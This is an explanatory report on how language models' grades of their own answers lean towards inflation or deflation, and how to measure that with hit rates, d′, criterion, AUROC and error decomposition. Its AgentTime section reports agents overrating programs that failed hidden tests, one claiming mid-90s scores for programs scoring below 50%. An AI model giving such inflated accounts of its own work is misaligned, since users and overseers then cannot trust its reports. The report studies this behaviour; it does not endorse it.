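# Inflation and deflation bias when language models grade their own answers

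## Self-grading and how its errors are measured

Self-grading is when a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, judges whether its own answer is correct without seeing the answer key. Developers use these grades to decide when a system should withhold an answer, whether a revised draft should replace the old one, and which of several attempts to train on. Grading errors in both directions partly cancel out over many answers, but errors that lean one way do not. A model that passes nearly everything lets its mistakes through, while one that fails nearly everything rejects correct answers. Self-grades show inflation if they are higher on average than the answers deserve, and deflation if they are lower.

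How often a grader's grades agree with the answer key is a poor guide to both inflation and deflation, so researchers need a few other quantities.

### Answering, then grading

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic described a form of self-grading that later studies reuse in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled an answer from a model, then prompted the model again with the question, the sampled text labeled "Proposed Answer", and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability that the model assigned to the first option P(True).

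Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, school mathematics and programming. Answers that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly matched how often answers were right. Adding examples mostly fixed that mismatch but did less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Graders of every size also found it easier to tell right from wrong in smaller models' answers, and Kadavath and colleagues noted that models tend to find their own samples more plausible.

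The text given to their models usually had no explicit indication of who had written it. Chat systems now label each speaker. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports up to 26% more confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own than in the same answer labelled as a user's.

### Verdicts, scores and P(True)

A yes/no verdict is the simplest grade. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, gives the model a question, some reasoning and a candidate answer, and the model must choose "correct" or "incorrect". The grader's pass rate is the share of answers it marks correct.

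When a model grades its answer with a number, such as its confidence from 0 to 100 or points for quality, the scores are often no finer than verdicts. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of responses on the usual 0–100 scale across six models. The scores also tend to be high. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models answered 10,000 reasoning problems and reported confidence mostly above 0.90, although their accuracy varied considerably.

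P(True) avoids the round numbers because it is calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, not from what the model writes. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, describes a current version in which the same model answers a multiple-choice question and then receives a True/False question about its choice. Phalod adds up the probabilities of the common spellings of "True", does the same for "False", and divides the first sum by the total of both. The method requires access to these probabilities, which users who see only text do not have. Its results also depend on the prompt's wording. On a test of common misconceptions, an audit-style prompt separated right from wrong answers noticeably better than the default prompt did for one small model, Qwen-1.5B.

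A cutoff turns any score into a pass/fail verdict, but it can discard information. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a participant who reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every incorrect one. These scores separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly, but a 50% cutoff would pass them all. A model that never marks its own answers wrong may therefore still produce useful scores.

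Choosing between one's own answer and another's is a different task from grading one's own answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, separates evaluations in which a model picks the better of two outputs, which estimate a win rate, from those in which it grades each output alone, which estimate an accuracy. Some studies find that models used as judges favour their own outputs; *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues for this. But neither kind of result can substitute for the other, because a model could choose its own answer in every pair while marking both answers wrong, and a model that passes all answers equally shows no favouritism.

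### Four outcomes and a signed average

With a yes/no grade and a trustworthy key, there are four possible outcomes, since each answer is either right or wrong and the grader either passes or fails it. Two rates summarise these outcomes. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that it passes.

Papers use different names for H and F. Fiedler calls H sensitivity and 1 − F specificity. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematics step by step, reports H as the true positive rate and 1 − F as the true negative rate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses "false-accept rate" for F and "false-reject rate" for 1 − H.

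Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. The pass rate is then *a*H + (1 − *a*)F: right answers that pass plus wrong answers that pass. Signed bias is the average grade minus the average true score, and for yes/no grades this means the pass rate minus the accuracy:

signed bias = *a*H + (1 − *a*)F − *a*

A positive bias is inflation, and a negative bias is deflation. The formula can be rearranged as (1 − *a*)F − *a*(1 − H), which is the share of all answers that wrongly pass minus the share that wrongly fail. A bias of zero means only that the two kinds of error are equally common. Fiedler says that a raw pass rate estimates accuracy without bias only when the judge is perfect, though an imperfect judge's pass rate can also equal the true accuracy if its errors happen to cancel at that particular accuracy.

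Take a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Five invented graders, all marking the same 100 answers, would do as follows.

| Grader | H | F | Pass rate | Signed bias (points) | Agreement with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | +40 | 60% |
| Fails everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | −60 | 40% |
| Passes 60% at random | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 52% |
| Lenient, with some skill | 95% | 50% | 77% | +17 | 77% |
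| Strict, with some skill | 50% | 5% | 32% | −28 | 68% |

The first two graders are equally useless, because their grades don't help a reader identify which answers are right. Their agreement with the key differs, at 60% and 40%, only because most answers are right. The random grader has no bias but is just as useless. All three lack discrimination, the degree to which grades separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average grade.

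The always-pass grader looks even better when more of the answers are right. If 90 of 100 answers are right, passing everything gives 90% agreement and an F1 score of about 95%. F1 is a common measure that combines the share of passed answers that are right with the share of right answers that pass. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) make the same point about fingerprint examiners in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*. If 90% of pairs come from the same finger, someone with no expertise who always says "same" is correct 90% of the time and may score higher than a competent but cautious examiner.

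Overall accuracy can hide grading errors in real evaluations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models grade GPT-5.4 mini's answers to questions about images. When a plausible explanation accompanied each answer, the graders' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but their rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. They also accepted more right answers, which nearly offset the loss. A high hit rate alone can also mislead. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled so many solution steps "Correct" that its hit rate was high whichever model had written them.

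Accuracy also limits signed bias. A model that is right 95% of the time can inflate its score by at most 5 points, but could deflate it by up to 95. Even if a grader's H and F stay fixed, its bias can change sign as the questions get easier. The lenient grader in the table, with H at 95% and F at 50%, would show a bias of +39 points on questions where 20% of the answers are right, and about −2 points where 95% are. Comparing signed bias between models of very different accuracy is therefore risky, and a study that reports H and F separately is much more informative.

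*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the signed average to the study of models grading themselves. It defines self-bias as the model's expected quality score minus the true quality, averaged over all samples. The expected score is the average over repeated gradings of one answer, which can differ from a single grading. On problems from a mathematics test set, the true score was 1 if the final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise, so self-bias could range from −1 to 1. For translation, the scale ran from 0 for a flawless text down to −25. The true score there came mostly from an automatic metric that compares the output with a reference translation, with human ratings of a small sample as a check.

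Because large errors in one direction can balance many small errors in the other, Xu and colleagues added a second statistic, distance skewness. It is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when they all have the same nonzero value. The name "self-bias" can be misleading because the formula includes no comparison with anyone else's work, so a model that grades every author generously will also have a positive self-bias.

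### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, a framework that took shape in the mid-twentieth century for yes/no decisions under uncertainty, splits H and F into two more informative numbers. It assumes that each answer gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is right. Right answers tend to give more, wrong answers less, and the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The grader passes whatever exceeds a threshold. With z as the function that turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 95% is about 1.64), the two numbers are:

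d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains d′ and c for language models. Discrimination is measured by d′, the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint, and it represents how much evidence the grader requires before it marks an answer correct. Here a right answer counts as the signal and a pass as "yes", so a negative c means a lean towards "correct". If a study instead treats an error as the signal, a negative c means a readiness to find fault.

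The last two graders in the table have the same d′, about 1.6, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their criteria are about −0.8 and +0.8, which means the second has a stricter threshold for passing an answer. Neither their signed biases (+17 and −28) nor their agreement with the key (77% and 68%) would show that they differ only in threshold. A grader with a neutral criterion can still be biased. With the same d′ and c at 0, a grader of this 60%-accurate model would underestimate its accuracy by about 4 points, because there are more right answers to fail by mistake than wrong ones to pass.

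In data from Robson and colleagues, fingerprint experts said "same" to 77% of matching pairs and novices to 70%. On pairs that did not match, experts said "same" 12% of the time and novices 52%. The pooled counts give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the novices, and a criterion (c) of about +0.2 and −0.3. The experts were better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, and they were also more careful about declaring a match. In language models, too, the criterion can change while sensitivity stays the same. Servajean and Servajean shifted it in GPT-5 and two other models by stating in the prompt which mistake would be worse.

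The formulas fail when a pass rate is 0% or 100%, because z is minus infinity at 0% and infinity at 100%. For a model that passes every answer, d′ is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Robson and colleagues describe two corrections. One replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of right answers for one rate and wrong answers for the other. The other, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of passes and 1 to the total, for both right and wrong answers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damaged buildings, applies the log-linear correction to both rates whenever either is 0% or 100%, so that the correction does not bias c.

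When H and F are at or near 0 or 1, the corrected c depends partly on how many questions the researcher asked. For the grader that passes all 60 right and 40 wrong answers, the log-linear correction gives a c of about −2.3 and a d′ of about 0.15, which is above 0 only because the counts are unequal. With 600 right and 400 wrong answers, the same behaviour gives a c of about −3.1. In such cases it is safer to compare the raw H and F, or their difference H − F (Youden's J), which needs no correction and is 0 for any grader without discrimination.

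d′ also rests on the assumption that the evidence for right and wrong answers has the same spread. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* using the probabilities that four open models gave to their own trivia answers, and the ratio of the spreads ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. Checking the assumption requires more than one pair of H and F, which scores and P(True) provide because each possible cutoff gives another pair. Plotting all the pairs gives a curve, and the area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Phalod's tests of P(True), Qwen-7B reached 0.886 on science questions, while TinyLlama reached only 0.363 on the questions about misconceptions, which means it tended to give its wrong answers higher scores.

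AUROC measures how well grades separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average grade, while signed bias compares only the average grade with accuracy. In Cacioli's example, Model A reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. Model A has a signed bias of zero and Model B has one of +8 points, but only Model B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust.

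All of these quantities assume that the answer key is correct, but it can be wrong. Cacioli revised the paper after finding that the automatic scorer had rejected 53% of the answers that human readers judged correct for one model and 26% for another, mostly because it failed to detect a correct name inside a longer sentence. Correcting the scorer raised one model's measured accuracy by 13.3 points. If that model had been grading itself, the faulty key would have added 13.3 points to its apparent inflation, even though its grades were the same.

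## Bias across runs and bias across questions

Signed bias is an average, so it doesn't show how a grader's errors are distributed across questions and runs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same grading prompt can produce a pass on one run and a fail on the next. A model with a bias of +20 points might pass the same wrong answers on every run, or different ones each time. Repeating the grading helps only with errors that vary between runs.

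### Ten answers, four graders

Suppose a model grades the same answers many times with the same prompt, and let p(i) be the share of gradings in which it passes answer *i*. Let y(i) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's average error on the answer is p(i) − y(i), and its signed bias is the average of these errors over all answers.

A grader is consistent across runs if every p(i) is near 0 or 1, because its verdict on a given answer then rarely changes. It is consistent across questions if every answer has nearly the same p(i), or chance of passing. A grader can be consistent in one way without the other. A perfect grader has a p(i) of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so it is consistent only across runs. A grader that tosses a coin is consistent only across questions, because every p(i) is 0.5.

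A model has across-run bias when it makes the same grading error each time it grades the same answer. It has across-question bias when its errors over many different questions are mostly too generous or mostly too harsh. Consistent grades are not enough to establish either bias without knowing which answers are right. Four hypothetical graders show how the two biases combine. Each marks the same ten answers, six of which are right.

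| Grader | p(i) for the six right answers | p(i) for the four wrong answers | Signed bias | Wrong grades per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for all | 1 for all | +0.4 | 4 |
| B | 0 for all | 0 for all | −0.6 | 6 |
| C | 1 for four, 0 for two | 1 for two, 0 for two | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0.8 for all | 0.8 for all | +0.2 | 4.4 on average |

A and B have both biases. Claude Sonnet 4's grading in *Hard2Verify* came close to A's, even on steps it had written itself.

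C has only across-run bias. Its signed bias is zero because two wrongful passes balance two wrongful fails, but it makes the same four mistakes on every run, so averaging over runs doesn't remove them. D tends to pass answers, but its verdict on any answer can change between runs, so two runs agree about a given answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Majority voting over repeated runs makes D look more reliable but increases its bias. With three runs, each answer passes the vote about 90% of the time, and the signed bias rises from +0.2 to +0.30. With eleven runs, each answer passes about 99% of the time, and the bias reaches +0.39. With enough runs, D behaves like A. The same happens to a grader that passes 60% of answers at random, which starts with no signed bias. Averaging the verdicts into a score would leave every answer at 0.8 and the bias at +0.2.

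Voting helps if most gradings of each answer are correct. If a grader passes every right answer 80% of the time and every wrong answer 30% of the time, the accuracy of its majority vote would approach 100% as the number of votes grows.

A common formula for repeated checking gives the wrong result for graders like C. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a model to check each chain of reasoning three times. If each check wrongly passes a flawed chain with probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance that all *n* checks pass it is pⁿ. C passes half of the wrong answers, so the formula predicts that only 12.5% of them will pass three checks. In fact 50% pass any number of checks, because C always passes the same two wrong answers. The formula holds only if every wrong answer has the same chance of passing.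 When some are much more likely to pass than others, repeated checks catch fewer errors than it predicts.

### Shift, question-specific error and run noise

For grades on a numerical scale, a simple model splits the error in the score of answer *i* on run *r* into three parts:

error(i, r) = b + q(i) + n(i, r)

Here b is the signed bias, or model-wide shift. The question-specific error, q(i), recurs whenever the model grades answer *i*, and it averages to zero over the questions. The run noise, n(i, r), changes from one grading to the next and averages to zero over the runs. If the parts are uncorrelated, the average squared error is b² plus the variance of q plus the variance of n.

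Research on human judgement has a similar scheme. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies the work of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein to radiation oncology, where doctors outline the tissue to be treated. One doctor may consistently draw larger outlines than another, a difference called level noise. That doctor's tendency corresponds to b. Pattern noise is inconsistency in how doctors respond to particular cases. It includes a doctor's recurring reaction to a particular type of tumour, which corresponds to q(i), and occasion noise, which comes from passing conditions such as fatigue and corresponds to n(i, r).

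Averaging over runs, adding questions and subtracting the mean error each deal with a different part of the error. Averaging over R runs divides the variance of the run noise by R but leaves b and q(i) unchanged. Adding questions makes the estimate of b more precise, because the question-specific errors increasingly cancel in the average, but it does not improve any individual grade. Subtracting the mean error, which requires some answers with known scores, removes b but leaves q(i) and the run noise.

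For yes/no verdicts, the average squared error is the share of wrong grades, so the same split applies to the four graders.

| Grader | Shift squared | Question-specific variance | Run noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

A, B and D get the 0.24 because each treats all ten answers alike, so its error differs between right and wrong answers. Subtracting A's mean error from its grades would give every answer a score of 0.6, which is unbiased on average but useless for finding the mistakes. The same correction would leave C's grades unchanged.

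For estimating signed bias alone, new questions help more than new runs. With 100 gradings, the standard error of D's bias is about 0.06 if D grades 100 questions once each, and about 0.16 if it grades 10 questions ten times each. But only repeated grading can separate q(i) from n(i, r). On a single run, D looks the same as a grader that always passes the same 80% of answers, right and wrong alike.

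### Repeated grading of other people's work

Several researchers have asked models to grade the same material repeatedly. In nearly all of these experiments, the models graded work that was not their own, so the results show how repeatable model grading is in general and are only indirect evidence about self-grading.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) has the most complete design. Twelve models each scored the same 977 student essays three times. The essays were practice pieces for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, and human evaluators on essay-correction websites gave the reference scores. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, although no outside party confirmed the date they were recorded.

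The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because adding or subtracting a constant does not affect a correlation.

Because every model scored every essay several times, Sunkavalli could estimate the variance from each part of the additive model. Differences in average severity between the models made up 16.7% of the total variance in scores. Disagreements between models over particular essays made up 14.3%, and differences between repeated scorings of one essay by one model 7.8%. Most of the rest reflected differences between the essays. These shares describe how the models differ from each other, so they omit any error shared by all the models. The twelve models scored the essays 88 points too low on average, and none of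 that shared shift counts towards the 16.7%.

Randomness in sampling explains very little of the severity. Sunkavalli set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0.7 and repeated part of the experiment at 0, where a model nearly always picks the most probable word. Average scores moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000 in any of the 11 models tested. Sunkavalli had planned this check for only six of them and added the others later. Temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, so lowering it made the models more repeatable but not much more lenient or severe.

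More runs would hardly have improved the scores. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 191 points after averaging three runs, and based on the estimated run noise, unlimited further runs would remove only about 2 of those points. Subtracting each model's mean error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error to 160 points. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores, since one website score per essay is an imperfect measure of quality.

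The remaining errors matter when scores become pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Correcting its average severity reduced the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

The additive model uses a single number for b, which can misdescribe a grader whose shift depends on the quality of the work. In Sunkavalli's data, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because essays with unusually high human scores include some that the humans overrated. To avoid the artefact, Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays with two human raters each, sorted the essays by one rater's score and measured the models' errors against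 the other's. The pattern remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in one.

The shift also depends on the instructions and the model version. When the scoring guide was reworded, the order of the models from lenient to severe mostly held in Portuguese but changed much more in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A measured shift is therefore specific to the model version, prompt and kind of work.

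Smaller models can be even more repeatable but less accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two such models score 300 responses from a small GPT-2 model three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same responses.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
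| Average absolute error (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias (points) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama-3-8B's scores were more repeatable than the other model's but less accurate. Overrating accounted for about 92% of its total error in points, so subtracting 23 points from every score would greatly reduce the error, though the correlation with human ratings would remain at 0.275. The human annotators agreed unusually closely for open-ended writing, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The two models correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the humans, so they may share some question-specific errors, and a second model's agreement would be weak evidence that a score is right.

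Models often give highly repeatable judgements when researchers remove the randomness. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models judged full datasets five times at temperature 0 with each of three prompts, and agreement between runs was always at least 95.5%. This agreement rate doesn't measure whether the judgements were correct, so graders like A, B and C would all score 100%.

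### When verdicts change

Other experiments found much less stable verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on several tasks and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they chose the better of two conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56.

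Alpha corrects for agreement that arises only because one label is common. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of raters who use one label 95% of the time and would agree on about 90.5% of items by chance. D agrees with itself 68% of the time, but its alpha would be about 0 because none of that agreement depends on the answer. C's alpha would be 1. A's alpha is undefined because A always gives the same verdict, which leaves no variation to measure. Alpha therefore cannot detect inflation, and a grader that makes the same mistakes on every run can still have an alpha of 1.

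Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking a majority vote over three runs slightly raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for the two labels) on the summary task, from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Three votes cannot remove all the noise between runs, but Qwen was already fairly consistent, so most of its remaining errors probably recur from run to run. With random sampling turned off, all three models were slightly less accurate than in an average single run. Each model then repeated the same verdict, which was not always the one most of its sampled runs would have given.

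In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each choose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that question. These disagreements were concentrated in a few questions. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight questions per judge exceeded 20%. Yagubyan also grouped the questions by their rates. Averaged over both judges, the rate was 2.9% for one group of 14 questions and 23.6% for the other 15, but grouping them this way guarantees some gap.

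Some of this apparent noise may be systematic error. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that always chose the first answer would seem to change its verdict about half the time, even though it made the same error on every run. At temperature 0, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the design does not show how much of the original rate came from answer order.

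Yagubyan also calculated that a single trial matched the judge's 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time and 11 trials were enough to match it 95% of the time. Yagubyan treats the mismatches as incorrect outcomes, but the reference was the judge's own majority, not a human verdict or an answer key. Voting therefore made the judges' opinions more stable, but there is no evidence that it made them more accurate. This experiment is also a partial exception to the rule about other people's work, because GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair.

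Unstable individual grades can still produce a stable average. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the measure. That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. The intervals do not show whether the grader consistently inflates or deflates scores, because a grader that inflated every run by the same amount would have equally narrow ones.

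### The missing experiment on self-grades

No published study appears to have had a model repeatedly grade each of its own fixed answers over many questions. The terms "across-run bias" and "across-question bias" also do not seem to be established, so this report defines them from the statistics above. The self-bias measure used by Xu and colleagues averages over both runs and questions, but a single average cannot distinguish C from a grader that makes no errors.

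*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for models that judge other work, between intrinsic consistency, which is how stable a judge remains when the prompt's wording changes, and alignment with human ratings. A judge could be consistent in this sense and still vary between identical runs.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) comes closer to repeated self-grading. Models answered questions about images that tend to make them fall back on memorised patterns, then stated their confidence in each answer. Over five runs, they were right 17.9% of the time and reported an average confidence of 91.3%, an inflation of about 73 points. Their answers matched from run to run 92.8% of the time, so they were mostly rating the same mistakes again. But the models answered the questions again in each run,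 and an average confidence does not show whether the rating of any particular answer stayed the same.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports deflation in a model's ratings of 345 survey responses it had written, though these were ratings on a survey scale, not grades of right or wrong. The ratings were 0.23 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.46, so the average shift accounts for only about a fifth of the squared error. An independent method based on the similarity of meaning between texts had almost no average shift (+0.08), but its errors varied so much more that its squared error was over three times as large. The model rated each response only once, so the other four-fifths of its squared error could be question-specific, run noise or both.

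## Measured inflation and deflation

When researchers check self-grades against hidden tests, answer keys or human experts, they mostly find inflation. A few studies report deflation, but none is as clear as the best cases of inflation. The most recent report of deflation concerns a model whose work was so good that the model had almost no room to overrate it.

### Programs scored by hidden tests

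In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) mainly studied whether AI agents can control how long they work. In preliminary runs, they also asked the agents to grade their own programs. The tasks came from ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new version from scratch. The agent can run the original program but has no internet access. Hidden tests then score the new version from 0% to 100%.

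The task prompt ended by telling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to print a score from 0 to 100 for their programs before stopping, "estimated from your own sense of effort". Their programs passed 65.1% and 60.5% of the tests, respectively, and both models overrated them by about 20 points on average. The self-scores were often near 80 even when the real score was much lower. They had little correlation with the real scores, so a user could not have relied on them to identify the failed programs.

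Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol instead finished the task and were then asked, "How well did you do?" Sol consistently overrated itself, and on several runs it claimed a score in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50%. Opus 5 underrated its work most of the time, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86 to each of two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

Measured bias went from positive for Opus 4.8 to negative for Opus 5, but this may not reflect a change in how Anthropic's models rate themselves, because the request and the quality of the work also changed. Opus 5 averaged 96.8% in the follow-up experiments, so even if it had given itself 100 every time, its scores would have been only 3.2 points too high on average. Sol averaged 82.0%, so its scores could have been up to 18 points too high on average. If both models had given every program 86, Opus 5 would have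 shown a bias of about −11 and Sol one of +4.

Opus 5 wasn't harsh on every task. On one based on the source code of the PHP programming language, both models overrated their programs by at least 55 points. They recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed about 70%, while the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Neither request mentioned tests, so a model asked how well it did might reasonably rate how much of the program it finished or how hard it worked. Part of the gap would then come from the two scores measuring different things. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give no average error for Sol or Opus 5, and they report self-scores only for these four models, not for the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 used in their main experiments.

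Some of the error may come from a lack of evidence, since the hidden tests leave nothing in the session for an agent to read. In a separate test, the agents estimated how long a finished run had taken. Sol's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.07 when timestamps were visible in the session, but by a factor of 5.38 without the timestamps and other clues.

### Saying yes to most answers

In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) tested a method that uses a model's internal gradients to detect false answers. For comparison, they prompted each model to judge whether its own answers were correct. They used four sets of factual questions and eleven open models from the Qwen, Falcon, Gemma and SmolLM families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Another language model labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known correct answer, and a manual review of 500 of these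 labels found almost no disagreements.

The models output "yes" for about 78% of queries, whether or not the answer was right. Kamat and colleagues balanced the data so that right and wrong answers were equally common. If the 78% applies to that balanced set, the signed bias is about +28 points.

That bias depends on the balancing and would shrink if more of the answers were right. The finding that the models barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones is more robust. On trivia questions, their verdicts were correct only 49.1% to 54.1% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that accuracy is (H + 1 − F)/2, so the gap between the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F was between about −2 and +8 points. The largest Gemma model did best. Given its 78% pass rate, it would have passed about 82% of its right answers and 74% of its wrong ones.

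The models' output probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were wrong than their self-assessments were. A score based on the highest next-token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for the self-assessments.

These models are small by current standards, so the 78% figure is good evidence that small open models tend to approve their own answers, but weak evidence about the largest models.

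### The same grade on easy and hard tests

Suppose a model gives itself 80% on every answer. On a test where half of its answers are right, its signed bias is 80 − 50 = +30 points. On a test where 95% are right, the bias is 80 − 95 = −15 points. One study would report inflation and another deflation, even though the model graded the same way in both.

*AgentTime* found a similar pattern with time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to forecast how many minutes a program would take before starting it, and both tended to guess around an hour and a half. Opus 4.8's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85, while GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes and its runs averaged 17.5. Both models' forecasts barely changed with the real length of the run, so Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to take about as long as it guessed.

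Psychologists have long known of a related pattern called the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on difficult questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and registered their main analyses in advance. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 to GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so all are several generations old.

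On the multiple-choice questions, each model reasoned step by step, chose an answer and stated how likely each option was to be correct. It rated its answer while giving it, not in a separate grading step. Average confidence across the question sets was 88% and accuracy was 79%, an inflation of 9 points. In one of the six sets, the models rated answers they had not produced, so that set did not measure self-grading.

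The direction of the bias varied between question sets. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, all except the smallest Llama model were underconfident. But these sets differ in subject, format and difficulty.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to change only the difficulty of a question. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real probability from US life tables. For each age in the range, they multiplied the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at that age, then added up the products. Only the width of the range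 changes, and a one-year range is much harder to hit than a 20-year range.

For the one-year range, the models' average reported confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, an inflation of 24.6 percentage points. For the 20-year range, their average reported confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, a deflation of 11.5 percentage points.

The averages hide large differences between models, six of which appear below.

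| Model | Stated confidence | True probability | Signed bias (points) | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | +26.8 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | +18.5 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | +2.8 | 0.053 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | −0.1 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 | 0.327 |

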